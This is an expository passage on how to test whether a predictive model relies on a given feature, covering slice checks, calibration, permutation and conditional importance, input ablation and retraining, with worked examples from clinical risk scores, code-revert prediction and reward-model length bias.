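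None of these comparisons showed which inputs the score used. Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs and objective, so they knew that race was not an input and that cost was the target. A good predictor of cost that used race would probably have produced much the same table, with similar costs at each score and more illness among Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the target by training new models the same way, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The developer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

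Changing the inputs can also change who reaches the top group. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used the synthetic records to train two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details, including race. For every programme size they tried, the 128-input model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. An auditor who saw only that more Black patients had reached the top group could not tell whether the developer had changed the target or the inputs.

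## Domain intuitions as hypotheses

The engineer's intuition about size contains two claims: that large changes are reverted more often than small ones, and that the predictor uses size. The engineer could test the first claim from outcomes alone. In the running example, the first claim is true, since 26% of large changes are reverted against 14% of small ones, but the second is true only of Model B.

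### Four possible results

A slice check shows whether the outcomes follow the intuition and whether the predictions follow the outcomes. The two answers can combine in four ways:

| | Predictions follow the outcomes | Predictions don't follow the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes follow the intuition** | The expert is right about these cases, and the predictor has the information, from the feature or from a proxy | The expert is right about these cases, and the predictor lacks the information or misuses it |
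| **Outcomes contradict the intuition** | The expert is wrong about these cases, or has a different question in mind from the one the outcomes measure | The predictor is wrong, and may share the expert's mistake |

Size gives examples of the top row. Model A's predictions follow the outcomes, while those of the predictor that uses only the author don't.

For the bottom row, suppose the engineer also expects changes merged on Fridays to be reverted more often, but the revert rate is 20% every day. Model A's predictions average 20% every day, matching the actual rate. Another predictor averages 24% on Fridays and 19% on other days. A language model might do this if its training data contained many warnings about Friday releases. An engineer who compared predictions only with their intuition would accept this predictor and reject Model A.

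The engineer should therefore look at the outcomes before judging the predictor, and allow for sampling error there too. With only 100 Friday changes, a 20% revert rate has a margin of error of about eight points, which is too wide to show whether Fridays are slightly worse.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

A result is hardest to interpret when the outcomes contradict the expert's expectation and the predictions agree with the outcomes. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from the mid-1990s. A research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of its models, a set of readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients overall.

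In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, although doctors would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment was effective enough to produce this difference. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

Comparing predicted and observed death rates among patients with asthma would not have exposed the problem, because both rates were low. The project's logistic regression also learned that asthma lowers risk, and fitting such a model brings the average gap between predicted and observed rates to zero on the training data for any yes-or-no input. The model can therefore pass the check even when the doctors are right about untreated risk.

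Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, call this applying a model to the wrong question. The model estimated a patient's chance of surviving with the usual inpatient care, but the hospital wanted to know the patient's chance of surviving at home. The original researchers had stated that they assumed the two would be similar for low-risk patients, but this assumption failed for patients with asthma.

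The same could happen with code. Suppose the company assigns its best reviewers to payment code, and only 8% of those changes are reverted. A predictor that gives these changes an 8% chance of being reverted is calibrated, but if a manager stops assigning the best reviewers because of that prediction, the revert rate may soon be much higher.

The pattern also appears in newer analyses. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They trained a model that adds up a separate, readable contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and it too gave asthma patients a lower risk. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025),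 in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, estimate from 1989 records that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's odds of dying by 20%, which would reduce an 11% risk to about 9%. They found the pattern with every type of model they used, so switching models would not have removed it.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how a physician edited the model's asthma term so that asthma patients received an average risk. The paper calls this edit conservative because their risk should arguably be above average. The edited model would overestimate deaths among asthma patients in the hospital's data and so fail the check that the original passed, although its predictions are closer to the risk of sending these patients home. Lasko and colleagues object that such edits don't fix the real problem, which is that the model predicts something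 other than what its users want to know.

An analyst needs to know how the outcomes came about to tell whether the expert is mistaken or has a different question in mind. Lengerich and colleagues had treatment records for some of their intensive care data. Patients with very high creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, had a lower risk of death than those with moderately high creatinine, and were also more likely to receive continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis. This supports treatment as the explanation for their lower risk but doesn't prove it.

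The 1990s project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team judged the networks too risky for real patients, reasoning that they must have learned the asthma pattern too. A slice check could have tested this without examining the networks' internals, by comparing their average predictions for patients with and without asthma. But the team worried more about similar patterns that nobody had thought of. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Doctors could have reviewed the average predictions for each of the 46 recorded features, but this would have missed combinations of features and anything the hospital didn't record.

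### How much a pass should change the engineer's mind

When the outcomes follow the intuition and the predictions follow the outcomes, it is tempting to conclude that the predictor uses the feature. Bayes' theorem shows how little support the result gives. Suppose the engineer starts out 50% confident that the predictor reads size, and otherwise thinks it reads only something correlated with size. Suppose also that the expected pattern appears in 95% of predictors that read size and 80% of those that read only a correlate. (These percentages are invented, but the second should be high, because training pushes models towards calibration in many slices at once.) If the pattern appears, the probability that the predictor reads size is

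0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%.

If it doesn't appear, the probability is

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 20%.

A pass raises the engineer's confidence by only four points, while a failure lowers it by 30, because the engineer already put the probability of a pass at 87.5%. The two possible conclusions, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the starting 50%: 0.875 × 54.3% + 0.125 × 20% = 50%. This means that the more likely a result is, the less it can change the engineer's confidence.

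A pass is equally weak evidence whatever someone's initial confidence. Someone who was 10% confident ends up at 12%, and someone who was 90% confident ends up at 91%. Repeating the check on next month's changes doesn't help much, because a proxy that was good enough to produce a pass this month will probably produce another.

A pass is strong evidence against the possibility that the predictor has no information related to size. Suppose the engineer gives that possibility a 20% chance, and gives 40% each to the predictor reading size and to it reading only a correlate. Suppose also that a predictor with no such information would show the pattern 5% of the time. After a pass, the probability of no information falls to about 1%. The probability that the predictor reads size rises to 54%, but the probability that it reads only a correlate also rises, to 45%.

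For stronger evidence that the predictor reads size, the engineer needs a pattern that would be unlikely otherwise. Here are two examples, again with invented percentages and a starting confidence of 50%:

| Pattern | Chance if the predictor reads size | Chance if it reads only a correlate | Confidence if the pattern appears | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average for large changes | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
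| A sudden drop at 500 lines | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| Higher average for large non-core changes than for small core ones | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

The drop at 500 lines would make sense at a company that requires a second reviewer above that length, so that changes of 510 lines go wrong less often than changes of 490. A predictor that relies on size could learn this. We would also expect a predictor that relies on the number of reviewers to change its predictions at exactly 500 lines, but not one that relies only on core code. Real data can contain such jumps. Lengerich and colleagues found that pneumonia patients' risk of death rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure falls below 80.

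The engineer must name the 500-line threshold in advance. Suppose they instead check 20 thresholds and report any drop, and each of the 19 irrelevant ones has a 5% chance of showing a drop by luck. They would find at least one drop 64% of the time with a predictor that uses only a correlate of size, and 85% of the time with one that uses size itself. Finding a drop would raise their confidence that the predictor uses size to only 57%.

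The last pattern in the table uses cases where the feature and its proxy disagree. In the running example, 1,000 large changes don't touch core code and 1,000 small ones do. Model A averages 10% for the large non-core changes and 30% for the small core ones, while Model B averages 26% and 14%. Because the models rank the two groups in opposite orders, this check distinguishes the models much better than slicing by size alone. This check works only for proxies the engineer has thought of and recorded.

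A pass is also weaker evidence when more good proxies exist. If nothing else the predictor could read were correlated with size, the 80% might drop to 5%, and a pass would raise the engineer's confidence to 95%. An analyst can look for such correlations in a table with a few dozen columns, but this is harder when the predictor reads free text.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

"The predictor relies on size" is an explanation of the predictor's behaviour. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that fits an expert's intuition is plausible for that reason alone, whether or not it is faithful. For Model A, the size explanation is plausible but false.

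Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it. They also argue that people's judgements of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness, since anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation.

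An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights would help users tell which answers to trust, but they would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Similarly, the engineer might make good decisions by treating Model A as if it used size, as long as large changes mostly touch core code.

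Predictors that work differently can pass the same slice checks, so calibration doesn't measure faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a 2026 paper, takes up Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction and cites earlier work on a similar weakness in explanation methods. Some methods give the same explanation even after the model's weights are randomised, so their output can't be explaining the model. The paper also cites the argument that faithfulness requires a counterfactual test, which changes something and observes the effect.

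*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that any such test needs a precise claim. "The predictor relies on size" is too vague. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because an explanation may hold for some inputs and not others. If a predictor used size only for changes by new authors, for example, the engineer's explanation would be right for a fifth of cases.

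### How people choose and explain slices

People seem to judge a model by whether it agrees with their intuitions. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, asked 15 people to test a diabetes risk model by changing a sample patient's age, weight and smoking status. Participants trusted the model less when it contradicted their expectations. One was surprised that the risk went up when weight went down, and another said that seeing no effect from smoking "makes me less confident". Their suspicion may have been justified, since the interface changed weight while holding cholesterol and other related features fixed, which can produce unrealistic patients. The sample was small and most participants had a background in science or technology, so the study can't show how common this reaction is.

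Intuition can also be a poor guide to which slices matter. In *Divisi* (2025), 13 data scientists used a tool that searches for notable subgroups in a survey of airline passengers. Four expected delays to be a major source of dissatisfaction, but delays rarely appeared in the subgroups the tool found. One participant then built a slice of passengers with long delays to check. Five participants wondered whether some of the patterns were random or spurious, which they could not determine from the tool.

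*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared groups defined by recorded attributes, such as age and sex, with subgroups that an algorithm found in medical images. On chest X-rays, the algorithm consistently found subgroups where the model's accuracy was below 60%, although it was around 90% in most subgroups. No group defined by recorded attributes had accuracy that low. On skin lesions, the algorithm found a subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with an accuracy of only 5%. This result is less alarming than it looks because the algorithm groups images partly by the model's predictions, so the subgroup may consist largely of false alarms.

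Once an algorithm has found a slice, someone has to say what its members have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this. They ran two slice-finding algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on a model that detects objects in photographs, and added a baseline of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices of 20 images and described a type of image they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then collected new images matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than on images of the same object in general.

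Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to test, and 51% of those were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted the slice well were no more likely to be correct. Among those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Three students saw each slice, and they gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices and three different descriptions for 30%.

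Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms mislead people by selecting errors. A slice might include many photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong but leave out those it got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore uses automatic slice discovery to generate hypotheses, and builds complete slices to test them. These hypotheses were also easier to test than the engineer's, because a claim about where a model fails can be tested with new cases alone. Testing a claim about which feature a model relies on requires evidence that separates the feature from its proxies.

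Johnson and colleagues propose countering confirmation bias by showing people examples that contradict their hypothesis. If the engineer looked only at Model A's top decile, they would see that 80% of the changes are large, which fits the idea that the model uses size. They would learn more by searching for large changes with low scores. Model A gives its lowest prediction, 7.5%, to 800 large changes, none of which touches core code.

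### Testing a predictor of research results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used slices to test whether a predictor relies on superficial features. Their system combines a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a tool that retrieves earlier papers. It reads descriptions of two ideas for the same research goal and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. It was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs.

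Expert intuition would have been a doubtful standard for this system. On 45 pairs about language processing, the majority vote of five researchers was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, and the system was right 64.4% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 15 points, but the result gives no reason to want a predictor that uses the same cues as the researchers.

Wen and colleagues first tested features that might mislead people. They split the pairs by whether the newer idea won, and again by whether the idea with the longer description won. Accuracy hardly differed in the first split, and in the second it was slightly higher when the idea with the longer description won.

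They then used a language model to generate more tests:

1. Show the language model five pairs, with the ideas that the system preferred in one group and those it rejected in the other, and ask how the groups differ. Repeat this to get 500 hypotheses, such as "the preferred ideas are more mathematical".
2. For every test pair, ask the language model whether the hypothesis describes the winning idea better than the losing one. If so, the pair supports the hypothesis.
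3. Keep the 289 hypotheses that between 25% and 75% of pairs support.
4. Compare accuracy on supporting and other pairs, and flag the hypothesis if accuracy on the others is below 62%.

They flagged 34 hypotheses and cleared 255. The table shows the averages and three examples:

| What the preferred ideas have more of | Accuracy on supporting pairs | Accuracy on other pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
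| Average of all 289 hypotheses | 81.3% | 68.5% | |
| Novel conceptual frameworks | 81.6% | 61.2% | Flagged |
| Designs tailored to particular data or tasks | 83.2% | 64.6% | Cleared |
| Advanced mathematical techniques | 79.7% | 73.8% | Cleared |

A system that used only one of these features would be right on every supporting pair and wrong on all the others. The results rule that out, but they don't show that the system ignores the features. The cut-off also makes some verdicts look more different than they are. The gap is 18.6 points for tailored designs and 20.4 points for conceptual frameworks, but only the gap for conceptual frameworks was flagged.

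A large gap doesn't show that a system reads a feature either. Suppose Model A is given pairs of one large and one small code change, exactly one of which was reverted, and its guess for the reverted change is the one it scores higher, with ties broken by a coin toss. It is right 90% of the time when the large change was reverted, but only 38% when the small one was. Wen and colleagues' method would flag size, which Model A doesn't read. The gap arises because the test sorts pairs by which change was reverted. Large changes usually have higher scores, for good reason, so any accurate predictor will tend to do badly on pairs where the small change was reverted. Wen and colleagues make a similar point about their flagged hypotheses, noting that it is inherently harder to recognise a complex idea that doesn't work.

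One of Wen and colleagues' tests avoids this problem by changing the input. They added the names of ten famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of the losing ideas. If the system favoured well-known labs, its accuracy should have dropped noticeably, and they report that it did not. Only the names changed, so no proxy can explain this result, but the test covers only one feature. For other features, they concede that they "cannot rule out the possible reliance on spurious features".

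## Ablating a feature in a fixed model

The test with laboratory names was informative because it changed one part of the input and left the rest unchanged. Ablation does the same with any feature, if the engineer can get the model's predictions for altered cases.

### Permutation importance

The most common way to remove a feature's information is to shuffle it. Leo Breiman introduced the resulting measure, permutation importance, in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It works with any model:

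1. Compute the model's average loss on the test cases, such as its Brier score.
2. Shuffle the feature's column, so that each case gets its value from a randomly chosen case. Leave the other columns and the outcomes as they are.
3. Run the same model on the altered cases and compute the average loss again.
4. Subtract the original loss from the new one. Repeat with several shuffles and average the results.

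These steps estimate the difference in expected loss that Ewald and colleagues defined. The altered data contains as many large changes as before, but size is no longer related to the outcome or the other features.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* divides the new loss by the original one. A ratio of 1 means scrambling the feature leaves the loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the loss. The ratio can fall below 1, for example if a model treats large changes as safer when they are riskier, because random sizes would then push its predictions in the wrong direction less often than the real ones.

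The paper also replaces the random shuffle with an average over every possible pairing of one case's feature value with another case's remaining data. For 10,000 code changes, this takes almost 100 million predictions. Another version splits the cases in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves, which takes only 10,000 predictions.

### Shuffling in Models A and B

Slicing by size gave the same result for both models, but shuffling size does not. The table shows each model's Brier score after shuffling one feature, averaged over many shuffles:

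| Feature shuffled | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14375 | 0.15055 |
| Size | 0.14375 | 0.15820 |
| Core code | 0.16500 | 0.15055 |
| New author | 0.15625 | 0.16225 |

Shuffling gives half of the changes the other size, which moves Model B's prediction by 18 percentage points if the author is new and by 10.5 points if not. Because Model B outputs the true revert rate for each combination of its inputs, its Brier score rises by the average squared movement: 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.18² + 0.8 × 0.105²) = 0.00765. With 10,000 cases, the standard error of this increase is about 0.0007, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

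The predictions are even clearer evidence than the loss. When the engineer shuffles size, none of Model A's 10,000 predictions change, but half of Model B's do. This comparison has no sampling error and doesn't require outcomes, so the engineer could make it on changes merged yesterday. The loss is still useful for judging whether using a feature makes the model more accurate.

Unlike any slice check, shuffling also distinguishes Model A from its twin, which uses the "protected" label instead of core code. Shuffling the label raises the twin's Brier score to 0.16500 and leaves Model A's at 0.14375. Shuffling core code raises only Model A's score.

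The size of the increase is harder to interpret. With core code shuffled, Model A does worse than a constant forecast of 20%, which scores 0.160, even though it still receives correct information about whether the author is new. A calibrated predictor that used only that information would score 0.154. Model A does worse than both because it uses the shuffled values as if they were correct and predicts a high risk for the wrong changes. Permutation importance therefore measures the harm from false information about a feature, which can be greater than the harm from having no information.

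### Impossible cases

Shuffling the "protected" label puts it on changes that don't touch core code, and the company's software never labels such changes "protected". Each twin uses only one of the two features, so its response to such a case is predictable. A model that takes both as inputs was never trained on cases where they disagree, so its training gives us no reason to expect a sensible response.

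*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that takes both sex and pregnancy as inputs. Shuffling the pregnancy values tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions other impossible combinations that shuffling can produce, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

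Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on simulated data with ten features whose true effects they knew. Five of the features had equal effects on the outcome. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions ranked them correctly. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature whose true effect was 20% larger. The linear regressions still ranked the features correctly.

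A simpler simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended only on a feature x₁, but a second feature, x₂, had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Where there was data, a random forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. There was almost no data with a high x₁ and a low x₂, or the reverse. In those cases, some trees relied on the nearest data with a similar x₁ and others on the nearest data with a similar x₂, so the forest's prediction depended on both features. Shuffling x₂ creates many of these cases, which makes x₂ look important.

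This is a serious objection to using permutation importance to learn what affects the outcome. It is less serious for the engineer's question, because the forest's output does change with x₂. Shuffling reveals that the forest uses x₂, but exaggerates how much x₂ affects the output in cases that occur in practice.

Linear models can also extrapolate badly. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression to house values in the Boston housing data, which has 506 records and 13 features. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the mean squared error by about 220 (in squared thousands of dollars). Guessing the average value for every house would give an error of only about 84. Unlike Hooker and Mentch's regressions, this one included products of pairs of features, which can become extreme when both features have unusual values.

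The same problem affected SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each feature contributes to a single prediction. For a house worth $8,800, SHAP used altered inputs for which the regression predicted values as low as minus $1 million. A random forest trained on the same data was much less sensitive to the shuffling. One likely reason is that forests average outcomes from their training data, so they can't predict a value outside the range of those outcomes.

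### Shuffling among similar cases

Conditional permutation tries to avoid impossible cases by changing a feature only in ways that fit the other features. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, study a version with these steps:

1. Train a second model, ν, to predict feature j from the other features.
2. For each case, compute the residual, rᵢ = xᵢⱼ − ν(xᵢ,₋ⱼ), which is the part of the feature that the others don't explain.
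3. Shuffle the residuals across cases.
4. Give each case the new value ν(xᵢ,₋ⱼ) plus its shuffled residual, and measure the increase in loss as before.

Suppose core changes average 400 lines and non-core changes average 100. A core change of 450 lines has a residual of 50. If a non-core change receives that residual, its new length is 150 lines, which is plausible.

The method assumes that the residuals are unrelated to the other features. If core changes vary in length much more than others do, a non-core change could receive a residual of −200 and end up with −100 lines. Borgonovo and colleagues show a similar failure with two strongly correlated features, where some new values fell outside the possible range. They fix this by converting each feature to a normal distribution by rank, shuffling the residuals there, and converting the results back, which keeps every new value within the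 range of the original data.

In the housing data, this reduced the importance of zoning from about 220 to 0.72. Another method Borgonovo and colleagues propose for generating realistic values gave 54 for the same feature and model. A conditional score can therefore depend heavily on how the analyst generates the new values.

Shuffling within groups that match on the other features is simpler for yes-or-no features. If the engineer shuffles core code only among changes with the same size and type of author, Model A's Brier score rises to 0.15735, compared with 0.16500 for an ordinary shuffle. The increase is smaller because only 32% of changes get a different value, instead of 50%.

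If the engineer shuffles size only among changes that match on core code and author, 32% of Model B's predictions change, but its Brier score stays at 0.15055. Among core changes by experienced authors, for example, large and small changes are equally likely to be reverted, so swapping their sizes makes some predictions worse and others better by the same amount. The conditional importance of size is therefore zero, even though Model B uses size and has no other information about core code.

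Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When a feature adds nothing about the outcome beyond the other features, its conditional importance tends to zero if either the model ignores the feature or the new values come from the right distribution. They call this double robustness and present it as an advantage because they want to find which features carry unique information about the outcome. It is a drawback for someone asking which features a model uses, since a good method of generating values can hide the model's use of a feature.

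The answer also depends on which columns the engineer matches on. Model B's only other input is whether the author is new, which is unrelated to size. Matching on that alone gives the same increase as an ordinary shuffle, 0.00765. Also matching on core code, which Model B never receives, reduces the increase to zero.

Very strong correlations also cause a problem for methods based on knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features. A copy should have the same relationship to the other features as the original, but otherwise be as unrelated to the original as possible. These aims conflict when two features are nearly identical, because a copy that closely follows one must also follow the other. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (Liang, Jemielita and colleagues, 2024) proves this for two normally distributed features with correlation ρ. The copy is uncorrelated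 with the original up to ρ = 0.5, but beyond that the correlation between copy and original is 2ρ − 1. At ρ = 0.9 it is 0.8, so replacing the feature with its copy removes little information.

In simulations modelled on Hooker and Mentch's, Liang and colleagues found that correlated features dropped in the importance ranking once ρ passed 0.5, even with a correctly specified linear model. They treat the drop as an error because the features' effects on the outcome had not changed. But some drop is appropriate for a conditional measure, because a feature has less unique information when another nearly duplicates it. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that the correct conditional importance in the original simulation falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9.

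### Features that hide one another

Even an ordinary shuffle can understate a model's reliance on information that several features share. Suppose a predictor makes Model A's prediction twice, once from core code and once from the "protected" label, and outputs the average. On real data, it is identical to Model A. If the engineer shuffles only the label, the prediction for an affected change moves half as far as Model A's would when core code is shuffled, so the squared error rises by only a quarter as much:

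| Features shuffled | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Label | 0.0053 |
| Core code | 0.0053 |
| Both, keeping each pair of values together | 0.0213 |

The separate increases add up to only half of the joint increase. If k identical features contributed equally to the prediction, shuffling one would give 1/k² of the joint increase. With ten features, shuffling any one of them would give an increase of about 0.0002, and the engineer might conclude that the predictor does not use core code in any form. Hooker and Mentch warn that the importance of a pair cannot be worked out from the scores for single features alone.

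In *The C-index illusion*, Da Silva and Alvares (2026) found a similar pattern in real data on hard-drive failures. They reproduced a published model that predicts how long drives last from readings the drives record about themselves. They measured its accuracy by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs in which the drive that fails first has the higher predicted risk. Like the AUC, the C-index is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for a perfect ranking. The model's C-index was 0.9595.

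Removing any one reading never reduced the C-index by as much as 0.03, the threshold they had set in advance. They then removed groups of related readings:

| Readings removed | C-index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9595 |
| Three related to age and usage | 0.8676 |
| Three related to physical degradation | 0.9617 |
| All six | 0.8829 |

The 95% interval for the drop from removing the age and usage readings runs from 0.084 to 0.100, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. However, the group tests were not part of the original plan, and da Silva and Alvares measured accuracy on the same drives they used to fit the model.

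The study also may not have ablated a fixed model. The paper describes removing the groups from a "frozen" fit, but the C-index without the degradation readings, 0.9617, is the same as that of a separately listed model fitted without them. Da Silva and Alvares may therefore have refitted the model after each removal. If so, the new fit could have compensated for a removed reading by giving more weight to the remaining ones, which can't happen when the model is fixed. The study is good evidence that testing features one at a time can miss a group that matters, but weaker evidence about how much the original model relied on each feature.

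The effect of removing a feature also depended on which drives were included. In an earlier version of the analysis, da Silva and Alvares used all the drives, and removing the number of hours a drive had been switched on reduced the C-index by 0.28. That result disappeared when they matched the published study's sample, which included healthy drives only if they were more than seven years old. Age is less useful for telling healthy drives from failed ones when all the healthy drives are old.

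An analyst has to choose which groups of features to test, because testing every combination soon becomes impractical and produces false alarms. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The analyst can start by grouping features that are strongly correlated, or ask an expert which ones measure the same thing. The engineer, for example, would list every feature that might reveal whether a change touches core code, then shuffle them together.

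### Blanked inputs

Images and text have no columns to shuffle, so analysts often black out part of an image or replace words with a placeholder. They then attribute any change in the prediction to the loss of the hidden information, although the black patch or placeholder itself may have caused it.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a model that correctly identified a tumour in a complete brain scan. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the model's answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, blacking out parts of the image pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when it left the central areas most likely to contain a tumour visible. An analyst who looked only at the changed answers would conclude that the model relied on the irrelevant areas.

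This effect is called missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the model gives each answer on blanked and complete inputs:

bias = Σ q(c) ln(q(c) / p(c)),

where p(c) is the share of complete inputs that get answer c, and q(c) is the share of randomly blanked ones. If a model finds tumours in 50% of complete scans and 10% of blanked ones, the bias is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero if the shares are the same. A high value doesn't prove that the blanks themselves are at fault, because random blanking can also hide tumours, so it helps to check the areas hidden in each scan.

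One solution is to train the model on blanked inputs so that they become familiar, but this changes the model under examination. Sridhar and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and correct its output. They replace its raw scores z for the possible answers with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the corrected answers on blanked inputs match the model's answers on complete inputs as closely as possible. They tested the method on medical images, exam questions and tables of patient data. On brain scans, explanations based on the corrected outputs better identified features that were enough to sustain the model's original prediction.

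This correction needs only the model's output scores, so the engineer could apply it to a vendor's predictor that provides them. But the importance scores then reflect both the predictor and the correction. The correction also treats two blanked inputs with the same raw scores identically, even if only one has lost something important. It can remove a general shift towards "healthy", but it can't establish why the prediction changed for a particular scan.

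### Editing images and text

A realistic edit changes one thing in an input without leaving a blank, so the result could plausibly occur. This can be more informative than comparing subgroups. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of collapsed lungs in patients with drains but only 60% in patients without them. The classifier may be using the drain as a clue, but the same gap could arise because patients without drains have smaller collapses, which are harder to see and often need no drain.

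An analyst could separate these explanations by using an image-editing model to erase the drains and leave the lungs unchanged. If the detection rate for those patients fell from 90% to 65%, the classifier would be relying heavily on the drains. If it stayed at 90%, harder cases would be the better explanation for the original gap. The analyst could also restore the lung to normal but keep the drain, to see whether the classifier still predicts a collapse.

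Both edits could introduce errors. Software that erases a tube might also blur the edge of the lung, which radiologists examine for signs of a collapse. A sensible control is to erase something irrelevant of about the same size, such as a monitoring wire, and check that the predictions stay the same. A radiologist should also check a sample of the edited images without knowing the classifier's predictions.

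The same approach can test a reward model, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. Developers often worry that reward models favour long answers regardless of content. A slice comparison of the average scores of long and short answers is only weak evidence of this, because long answers may be more complete and deserve higher scores. Rewriting an answer to make it longer without adding content is a more direct test, but the rewriter may also correct mistakes or improve the style.

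An analyst can reduce this problem by rewriting twice. In this invented example, a language model lengthens a set of short answers and then shortens the results again:

| Answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Naturally long answers | 7.0 |
| Short answers, original | 5.0 |
| The same answers, lengthened | 5.9 |
| The lengthened answers, shortened again | 5.5 |

Long answers score 2.0 points higher than short ones. Lengthening the short answers raises their score by only 0.9, so other qualities of long answers probably account for much of the difference. When the rewriter shortens the lengthened answers again, they still score 0.5 points higher than the originals, which suggests that it improved something besides length. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an estimate of 0.4 points for the effect of length itself.

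This estimate assumes that the rewriter's other changes affect both versions equally. They may not, since the shortened answers went through the rewriter twice, and shortening might remove useful details. The analyst can check for lost details by asking people to compare the content of the two versions. If the shortened answers have lost information, some of the remaining 0.4 points may be a reward for content instead of length.

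## Retraining without the feature

A new model trained without a feature can compensate by using other features, which a fixed model can't do. Retraining is therefore a good way to test whether a feature is worth including, but not whether an existing model uses it.

### Leave-one-covariate-out importance

The usual form of the method is leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for a feature). *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed it under that name, with these steps:

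1. Split the cases into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a model f on the training set, using every feature.
3. Delete feature j and train a second model, f₋ⱼ, on the same cases with the same method.
4. Compute each model's average loss on the test set, and subtract the loss of f from the loss of f₋ⱼ.

In the notation of Burk and colleagues, this estimates

LOCOⱼ = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

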